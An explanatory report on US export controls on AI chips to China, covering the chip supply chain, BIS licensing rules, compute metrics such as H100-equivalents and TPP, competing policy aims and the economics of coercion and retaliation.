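# Export controls on AI chips and retaliation between states competing for computing power

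## AI chips, who makes them, and how an export control works

An export control is a law or rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main target. It has since rewritten the rules repeatedly and pressed allies to adopt similar ones. China has responded with its own controls, notably on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Both governments also pay companies to make chips at home. They are competing for computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

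### What compute is for

A developer needs compute both to train a model and to run it. During training, thousands of chips process a huge body of text, images or practice tasks, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Every question to a chatbot requires new computation, and a model that reasons at length before answering, or works for hours on a programming task, requires much more.

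*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, argues that more compute gives a country an advantage in both training and running AI models. The country can train better models and test more ideas for improving them. It can also serve more users, allow more reasoning for each query and, as AI takes over parts of AI research, run more automated researchers. IFP was arguing against chip sales to China, so its estimates deserve some caution, but AI companies' budgets also suggest that compute matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, produces much of the public data on the subject. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips and the computing time to run them take 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it found a breakdown. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's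 AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Better chips are only one source of growth in compute. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from higher performance per chip. A developer without the best chips can therefore buy more of an older model or train for longer, though this takes more money and electricity. IFP estimated that with Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind, Chinese companies could build training clusters as capable as American ones at roughly 50% higher cost. A government that wants to limit a rival's total compute has to consider the number of chips the rival can get as well as their performance.

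### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialized for performing enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's are the best known. They are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. AMD sells competing chips, while Google and Amazon design their own.

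Nvidia's B300, the top version of its Blackwell generation of chips, first shipped in mid-2025, and its successor, Vera Rubin, is already on sale. Nvidia designs the B300, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it, building up the circuits in layers on discs of silicon. TSMC also makes chips designed by AMD, Google and Amazon. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers, which use light to etch features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these machines.

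Each Blackwell chip combines two of the resulting pieces of silicon, or dies, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the world's HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into a finished package. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

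A single chip is of little use to a company that trains large models. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro mount chips in servers, complete computers with their own power supply, cooling and network links. An H100 server commonly holds eight GPUs. Most Blackwells go into racks, cabinets of 72 GPUs that work almost as one machine. A B300 rack costs between $3 million and $4 million, according to reports collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A data centre houses thousands of servers and supplies them with electricity and cooling. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene will cost about $32 billion and need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

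Export controls are most effective at the stages of production where a refused buyer has few or no other suppliers. EUV machines have one supplier, leading-edge fabrication has one in practice, and HBM has three. Chip design is less concentrated, though Nvidia's market share gives the company unusual influence. Server assembly is harder to control because several companies can do it and finished servers can change hands without the chip designer's knowledge. Controls at the concentrated stages have constrained Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. US controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it has to use a separate manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

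Most of these narrow stages lie outside the United States. The US government can give orders directly to Nvidia and Micron. To block exports from a plant in Taiwan or a machine-maker in the Netherlands, it needs either another government's help or a law that applies to foreign companies, and it has tried both.

### The licence and the law behind it

The legal basis for the US controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president lasting authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its list of controlled items includes advanced AI chips, under code 3A090, and computers that contain them, under 4A090. BIS often changes the rules through an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it, and this helps explain how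 the rules can change so often.

BIS usually controls a sale by requiring a licence rather than banning it outright. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For a server full of H100s, the seller has needed one to ship to China since October 2022, and to deliver to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country since October 2023. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that a Singaporean cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) could buy the same server without a licence until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the November 2026 rule, which is based on use and requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rules also cover resale, so a Malaysian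 firm needs an American licence to resell the server to a buyer in China.

An application's chance of approval depends on the licensing policy that BIS applies to it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its own facts. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips, for buyers in China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under certain conditions. The H200 needed a licence both before and after the change, which affected only the chance of getting one.

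The Entity List, a separate instrument, names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Licence applications for these organisations usually face a presumption of denial. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. Within weeks it suspended the change from 10 November 2025, with a return scheduled for 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

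A country's export law ordinarily covers goods that leave its territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with certain American technology or tools. Advanced chip plants, including TSMC's, depend on American equipment and software, so the rule lets the US government restrict what they sell and to whom. The October 2022 controls created new versions of the rule for advanced chips and supercomputers. In December 2024, BIS extended it to more foreign-made items and added controls on HBM, changes that Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises.

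The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods that a foreign company makes outside the United States. From 2020 to 2024 the German company Robert Bosch sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of sensors and car software, all produced outside the United States. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the sales needed an American licence under the rule, and Bosch had none. Bosch reported itself, cooperated and in June 2026 agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the sales.

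After one of its Chinese customers was added to the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip equipment, shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to the customer without a licence. The goods were worth about $126 million. In February 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined the company about $252 million, twice the value of the transaction, which BIS described as the legal maximum. Whether such a fine deters sellers depends on the chance of detection. On a sale with a 50% profit margin, it outweighs the profit only if the seller expects a more than one-in-four chance of being fined. Individuals also risk prison under criminal law. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to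 China.

The government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 Act, so a rule that it stops enforcing but doesn't repeal can leave exporters at risk. The Biden administration published one such rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, imposing a worldwide licence requirement. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In the meantime, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking whether the rule covered their sales.

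### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Judging what these rules achieve requires knowing how much compute a country has. Counting chips is misleading because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight bits of memory, because the large AI companies commonly do.

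The conversion is simple but has a trap in it, as the B300 shows. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* lists 72 petaflops of 8-bit performance for a server with eight B300s, which makes 9 petaflops a chip (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). That figure assumes "sparse" arithmetic, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles its nominal speed. H100e uses "dense" arithmetic, without the shortcut, so the right figure for a B300 is about 4.5 petaflops. An H100 reaches just under 2. Then:

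4.5 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 2.3 H100e per B300

A million B300s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Dividing Nvidia's sparse figure for the B300 by the dense figure for the H100 would double that result. Nvidia rates the chips in its 72-chip racks about 10% faster than the same chips on their own, so each counts as roughly 2.5 H100e and a full rack as about 180.

BIS uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 (2,000 times 8). The limit on rented compute in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s.

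H100e measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but its usefulness also depends on memory, networking and software. The H200 counts as one H100e because it contains the same processor die as the H100, although its larger, faster memory makes it better at running finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with arithmetic slow enough to satisfy the US limits but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, where memory speed is usually the bottleneck.

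The H800, another chip for the Chinese market, had about the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but slower links to other chips. It too counts as one H100e, even though slow links matter when thousands of chips train a model together. IFP reports that Huawei's software is prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. An estimate of China's compute in H100e is therefore likely to understate the usefulness of its H20s for inference and overstate the usefulness of its Huawei chips.

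Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy. In November 2026 it introduced an index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the usual unit for comparing national stocks, mainly because the figures it needs are public for most chips.

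### Main dates, October 2022 to December 2026

AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) covers the period up to the H200 decision. With the later rules and bills added, the outline is this:

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extends licence requirements to more countries.
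- 2 December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and widens the foreign direct product rule.
- January 2025: the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with 15 May as the date for complying with most of it.
- April 2025: Washington requires licences for the H20, and Nvidia's sales of it to China stop.
- May 2025: the Trump administration says that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
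- July 2025: Nvidia announces that it will resume H20 sales, after assurances from Washington that licences will follow.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China.
- 15 January 2026: the January 2026 rule opens sales of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: the November 2026 rule takes effect, covering Chinese remote access to chips abroad and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.
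- 3 December 2026: the AI Overwatch Act (chip sales), the Chip Security Act (location tracking) and the Match Act (chipmaking tools) win final clearance to join the annual defence bill, the NDAA, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill as of 5 December.

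## Deciding what a control is for and how fast it can work

American policy on the H20, the H200 and the renting of chips abroad has changed direction several times since 2025. Lobbying and trade talks explain some of these changes, but American officials also disagree about what the controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises this disagreement, citing January 2026, when BIS reopened H200 sales just as Congress was taking an interest in restricting remote access (using chips in another country's data centre over a network).

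A government can have at least five aims in restricting chips. Each calls for a different rule and a different way of judging it.

| Aim | Rule that fits it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to an army | Bans on military buyers and uses, with checks after delivery | Whether military programmes obtain the chips |
| Keep a lead in frontier models, the most capable of the day | Limits on powerful chips for the whole country, including rented ones | How many months the rival's best models trail |
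| Keep the rival dependent | Sales of good but older chips | Share of the rival's computing done on one's own chips |
| Gain a bargaining counter | A restriction that officials can lift or restore quickly | What the rival concedes in return |
| Reserve scarce chips for buyers at home | Priority over all foreign buyers, friendly ones included | Waiting times and prices at home |

A rule that bars only military users may not achieve the military aim, because an army may need only a small fraction of a country's chips, and civilian companies can pass on what they buy or do the army's work themselves. The AI policy think tank IAPS concludes in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips after a sale, so exports to civilian firms will also help prohibited military users. If so, a government that worries only about the army still has a reason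 to restrict sales to the whole country.

People who want to preserve a lead in AI disagree about what to measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors, which makes the gap between the best models the natural measure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that gap at about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) objects to this measure. It compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them, and says the United States has about ten times China's capacity. China could match the best American model and still run far fewer copies of it. RAND's measure gives more weight to chips that are good at inference, such as the H20.

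The same figure can count as success for one aim and failure for another. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the AI compute available to China in 2027. An official who wants China to depend on American technology should welcome that figure, but one who wants to slow Chinese AI should be alarmed by it.

Using a control as a bargaining counter conflicts with most of the other aims, because the government has to be willing to give it up. Allies that gave up sales on security grounds may also object if Washington trades away the same restriction for, say, soybean purchases.

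The January 2026 rule made reserving chips for American buyers an explicit condition of exports to China. According to the Institute for Progress, exporters must certify that these sales will not lengthen waits for American customers or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* objects that BIS cannot verify this. The November 2026 rule may serve the same aim by accident. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American companies, which struggle to build enough data centres at home, could take over the capacity that Chinese tenants have to leave.

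The American debate has mostly been between denying China the best chips and selling it chips about a generation old.

### The case for denial

Denial works only if more compute produces better AI, China cannot soon make up the shortfall, governments can enforce the limit, and the resulting lead comes when it matters.

The shortfall is the best-documented of these premises. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against about 6.89 million for the United States.

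China produces so few AI chips that even limited sales to it are large by comparison. IAPS estimated that exports of 900,000 H200s would equal about two years of Chinese production, though the IFP range it used for that production allows anything from one and a half to four years.

Critics reply that denying China chips drives it to make its own. This objection is weaker if China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did, and its behaviour suggests that it would. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, reports that China's current five-year plan emphasises home-grown innovation. When the United States approved the H200 for sale, China in effect blocked imports to steer its companies towards domestic chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

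The value of a temporary lead over China depends on how soon AI has its largest effects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, expects AI to become transformative by 2028. It argues that tighter controls would let democracies set the rules for the technology and give them the best chance of engaging China on safety. If Anthropic is right about the date, even a lead that China later closed could be valuable. If the important uses of AI spread slowly over decades, a delay of a year or two would matter much less.

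### The case for selling older chips

A Chinese developer that can buy H200s has little reason to move to Huawei. Its engineers have spent years writing programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and moving a large training run to different hardware means rewriting and debugging much of that work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that continued sales deepen this dependence, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, likewise said on television in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

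On this view, refusing to sell chips to China protects Huawei from Nvidia, its strongest competitor. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong, told Pak that strict American controls leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Their customers pay for the development of the next generation of chips and expose faults in the current one by using it. Those chipmakers could eventually sell to the rest of the world. If Nvidia keeps the Chinese customers, it can spend the revenue on its own next generation. American developers stay ahead because only they can buy the newest chips, and Washington can still threaten to cut off China's supply.

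Whether selling H200s to China slows Huawei depends largely on what limits Huawei's growth. If Huawei is short of customers, every H200 sold in China takes business from it, but if it is short of memory and factory capacity, it will sell every chip it can make anyway, and the H200s will add to China's total computing power. The evidence for 2026 points to a shortage of supply. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers had been unable to keep up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027. Advocates of selling therefore have to argue that, in the longer run, the prospect of competing with Nvidia will discourage Chinese companies from investing in new capacity. They also need Beijing to let Chinese companies buy the chips, which it has been reluctant to do.

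Which chip counts as "one generation behind" also changes with each new release. The H200 stopped qualifying when Nvidia began selling Vera Rubin. If Washington keeps the limit at the H200, American chips will become less attractive to Chinese buyers as Huawei improves. If it raises the limit with each new generation, China's absolute computing power will rise.

### Dependence as a source of power

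Both strategies assume that China's dependence on American technology gives Washington power. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how such power arises. Networks for payments, data or components tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to exercise it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut off its rivals (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

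Chips fit the theory even though many of the hubs lie outside the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US authority to them. The panopticon effect also gives Washington a reason to prefer renting chips to China over selling them. Washington cannot observe a chip inside China, but a cloud provider in Malaysia knows its customers and can disconnect them. Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, recalls that some analysts saw rented compute as a source of leverage for this reason, although he favours the new restrictions.

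Farrell and Newman explain who can coerce whom, and *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, formally models how much a coercing state can extract. In their model, a dominant state can order its companies to stop supplying a foreign buyer. The state demands a concession, and the buyer complies only if this would harm it less than losing the supply. The state's power therefore equals the buyer's loss from a cut-off, which depends on the buyer's alternatives. Other governments foresee the threat and can tax or subsidise their own companies to make them less dependent, but doing so sacrifices some of the gains from trade.

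One result is that power grows faster than market share. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If a supplier provides a share *s* of what a buyer spends on some input and then withdraws, the buyer's effective cost for that input rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily the buyer can substitute one source for another. With σ = 3, losing a supplier with a 50% share raises the cost by 41%. At an 80% share the rise is 124%, and at 90% it is 216%. A domestic industry that reduces a foreign supplier's share from 90% to 80% thus removes more than two-fifths of the damage that the supplier could do. This gives China a strong reason to build even an inferior chip industry, and gives the United States a reason to keep Chinese buyers supplied. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their old prices. Huawei cannot yet do that, so a cut-off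 today would hurt more than these figures suggest.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger also find that countries acting separately reduce their dependence too much. When one of them withdraws, the shared network becomes less useful to the rest, and no government considers that loss when deciding whether to withdraw.

In the model, the dominant state threatens to cut off the supply to win a concession, but would rather go on selling. When the aim is to keep a technological lead, withholding the supply is itself the purpose. A government that has already cut off the supply can still offer to restore it, but it may not get much in return. Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) models disputes between states that expect to quarrel again. The target resists because giving way now would weaken it in the next dispute. Drezner concluded that rivals are quick to sanction each other but win small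 concessions, while sanctions between allies are rarer and more productive. The United States and China clearly expect more disputes, so controls used for bargaining between them are less likely to win much.

### Why the effects are slow

Most chip controls stop new deliveries and leave installed chips running. If few chips retire during the year, the effect on a country's total compute is roughly

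share of compute lost = chips blocked ÷ (chips already installed + chips that would have arrived)

IFP's estimates for China show how much the installed stock matters. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on the German financial site AktienCheck, reports that China will have about 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2026 and was on course to add 1.3 million in 2027, half of it by remote access. According to the article's closing summary, Tim Fist of IFP expects the November 2026 rule to cut the whole 2027 addition roughly in half, though another sentence in the article could mean that only the remote part would be halved.

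If the rule halves only the remote part, China loses 325,000 H100e. That cuts its 2027 addition by 25%, but its total at the end of the year by only 11%, from 3 million to about 2.7 million. If the rule halves the whole addition, China loses 650,000 H100e and the total falls by 22%. Given the summary, the second reading is more likely, but the rule would have to stop all new renting to cause that loss through remote access alone.

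The amounts are doubtful. ServerNews also cites IFP but gives 4.6 million H100e now and 8.8 million in 2027, with remote access growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. The percentages hardly change with these figures, however. Halving the growth in remote access lowers the 2027 total by 10%, and halving total growth lowers it by 24%.

The November 2026 rule can work faster than an ordinary export control because, as Mint points out, it also covers existing leases. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* puts remote access at about 23% of China's current compute. If every lease ended and no new ones replaced them, China's total at the end of 2027 would be about 35% lower than otherwise. This is an upper limit, because BIS may license some providers and some tenants will find other chips.

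The effect of a lasting restriction also grows over time. Suppose China would have added another 1.3 million H100e in 2028. Halving the additions in both years would leave its total 30% lower at the end of 2028, compared with 22% lower a year earlier. The loss would approach 50% only once new chips greatly outnumbered those installed before the rule. Retiring older chips speeds this up, but not by much at first. The Institute for Progress found that earlier generations of chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years.

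Companies can delay the effect further by stockpiling. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably amassed large reserves of Nvidia chips, and that many H200s are in Hong Kong, from where Beijing could gradually let them in. Smaller developers are less protected. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Beijing company Moonshot rents most of its training compute, prefers overseas providers, and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access.

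Even Moonshot will not feel the full effect at once. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote compute mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. A model that has already passed that stage can still come out on time. Late releases can also have other causes. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it cannot have caused much of that delay.

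ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* measures the rule's effect by how much later China reaches a given level of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, two years after the rule begins. Stopping half would therefore delay China by five or six months. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in Chinese AI models, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them.

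The costs have come sooner. CNA reports that within about a week of the rule's announcement, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project that planned to rent compute to ByteDance. If Washington reviews the rule in early 2027, it will be able to count losses like these, but Chinese developers will still be releasing models they trained before the February deadline.

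## Setting the performance limit

Exporters need to know whether the chips they ship require a licence, and the phrase "advanced AI chip" is too vague to tell them. BIS therefore defines these chips by numerical limits on specifications that manufacturers publish and laboratories can check. It has changed those limits since 2022, largely because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below them.

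### Calculating a chip's processing power

The main number is total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the exact formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length.

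Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which arithmetic its maker advertises. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both speeds give a TPP of roughly 15,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The exporter must also use the dense speed, which is half the figure Nvidia usually publishes.

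- **H100:** NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.
- **H20:** Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 296 trillion, and 296 × 8 ≈ 2,370.
- **MI325X:** AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion without sparsity, and 2,614.9 × 8 ≈ 20,900.
- **B200:** NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists 36,000 trillion dense operations for a server with eight chips. Each chip therefore does 4,500 trillion, and 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

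The instruction to take the highest value matters for the B300. It is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits, but NVIDIA rates eight B300s at 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. That is 13,500 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 54,000. The B300 therefore counts as about 3.4 H100s in TPP, compared with 2.3 in H100e.

### The limits of 2022, 2023 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied its new control only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Measuring link speed made sense because it is important in large training runs. But a designer could avoid the control by keeping a chip below either threshold, and slowing the chip's links was easier than reducing its computing performance.

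Nvidia did that with the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe them in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need far more than AI developers do. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and adapted its software to make up for the slow links. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that some chips not covered by its first limit were nearly as good for training as the chips it restricted.

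In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion, as The National Law Review (2023) noted, and used TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It created two tiers:

- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density is at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

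BIS created an exception that let sellers of lower-tier data-centre chips notify it in advance instead of applying for a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

The density limit is meant to stop a buyer from assembling the equivalent of a restricted chip out of smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would do the work of one H100. But each would still have the H100's density of about 19.4, which would put it in the upper tier. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

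The cut-offs set a minimum size for an unrestricted data-centre chip. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, so its area must be at least 750 square millimetres. At a TPP of 2,400 or above, the density must be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres, more than current lithography can print as a single die. The most powerful practical design is therefore a very large die with a TPP just under 2,400.

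That chip is the H20, which uses the H100's die of about 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2,370, which gives it the density of 2.9 reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Both numbers fall below the lower tier's thresholds, TPP by about 1%. Nvidia disabled many of the processor's cores (41%, according to Wccftech) and must have slowed the rest, because 8-bit speed fell by 85%. The H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s because link speed no longer counted towards the limit.

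The January 2026 rule kept these limits and added much higher ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. A chip must meet both limits, so a designer can't do what Nvidia did in 2022 and get a faster chip through by weakening only one of its features.

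BIS evidently set the new limit to fit two existing chips, the H200 and the MI325X. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the limit. A tariff announced at the same time fits the two chips even more closely. According to Pillsbury (2026), it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which covers the H200, and to chips in a second, narrower range around the MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but lower memory bandwidth, so the tariff doesn't apply to it.

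The table applies each set of numbers to the main chips, whenever their makers released them.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 control | October 2023 control | January 2026 review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,990 | 2,000 | Escapes | Caught | Inside |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Escapes | Caught | Inside |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Escapes | Escapes | Inside |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Caught | Caught | Inside |
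| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Caught | Caught | Inside |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Caught | Caught | Inside |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Caught | Caught | Outside |

To qualify for the band, a chip must meet other conditions besides performance. One is that it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the band.

### Why the H20 runs models well

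A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does only about two operations with each one. If each parameter takes up one byte, that is about two operations per byte. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so when it serves a single user, its processor is idle almost all the time and memory speed determines how fast the answer appears.

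The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s and the H100's 3,350. The H20 can therefore read a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, which makes the H20 about 19% faster. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) similarly estimates that the H20 is more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

The H20 loses this advantage when a provider serves enough users at once, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, which gives the processor more to do. On the same simple assumptions, the H20 is faster until about 44 users share each reading. Beyond that, the H100 is faster because it does arithmetic more quickly. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. Most training keeps the processor busy, as does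 reading a long prompt, and the H100 does such work up to 6.7 times as fast.

TPP is thus a reasonable guide to a chip's training performance but a poor guide to its inference performance. A B200 has 15 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth. In 2023, when BIS was mainly worried about training, leaving memory bandwidth out of the limit may have looked harmless. The omission became more serious as developers began to use more compute for long reasoning and agents.

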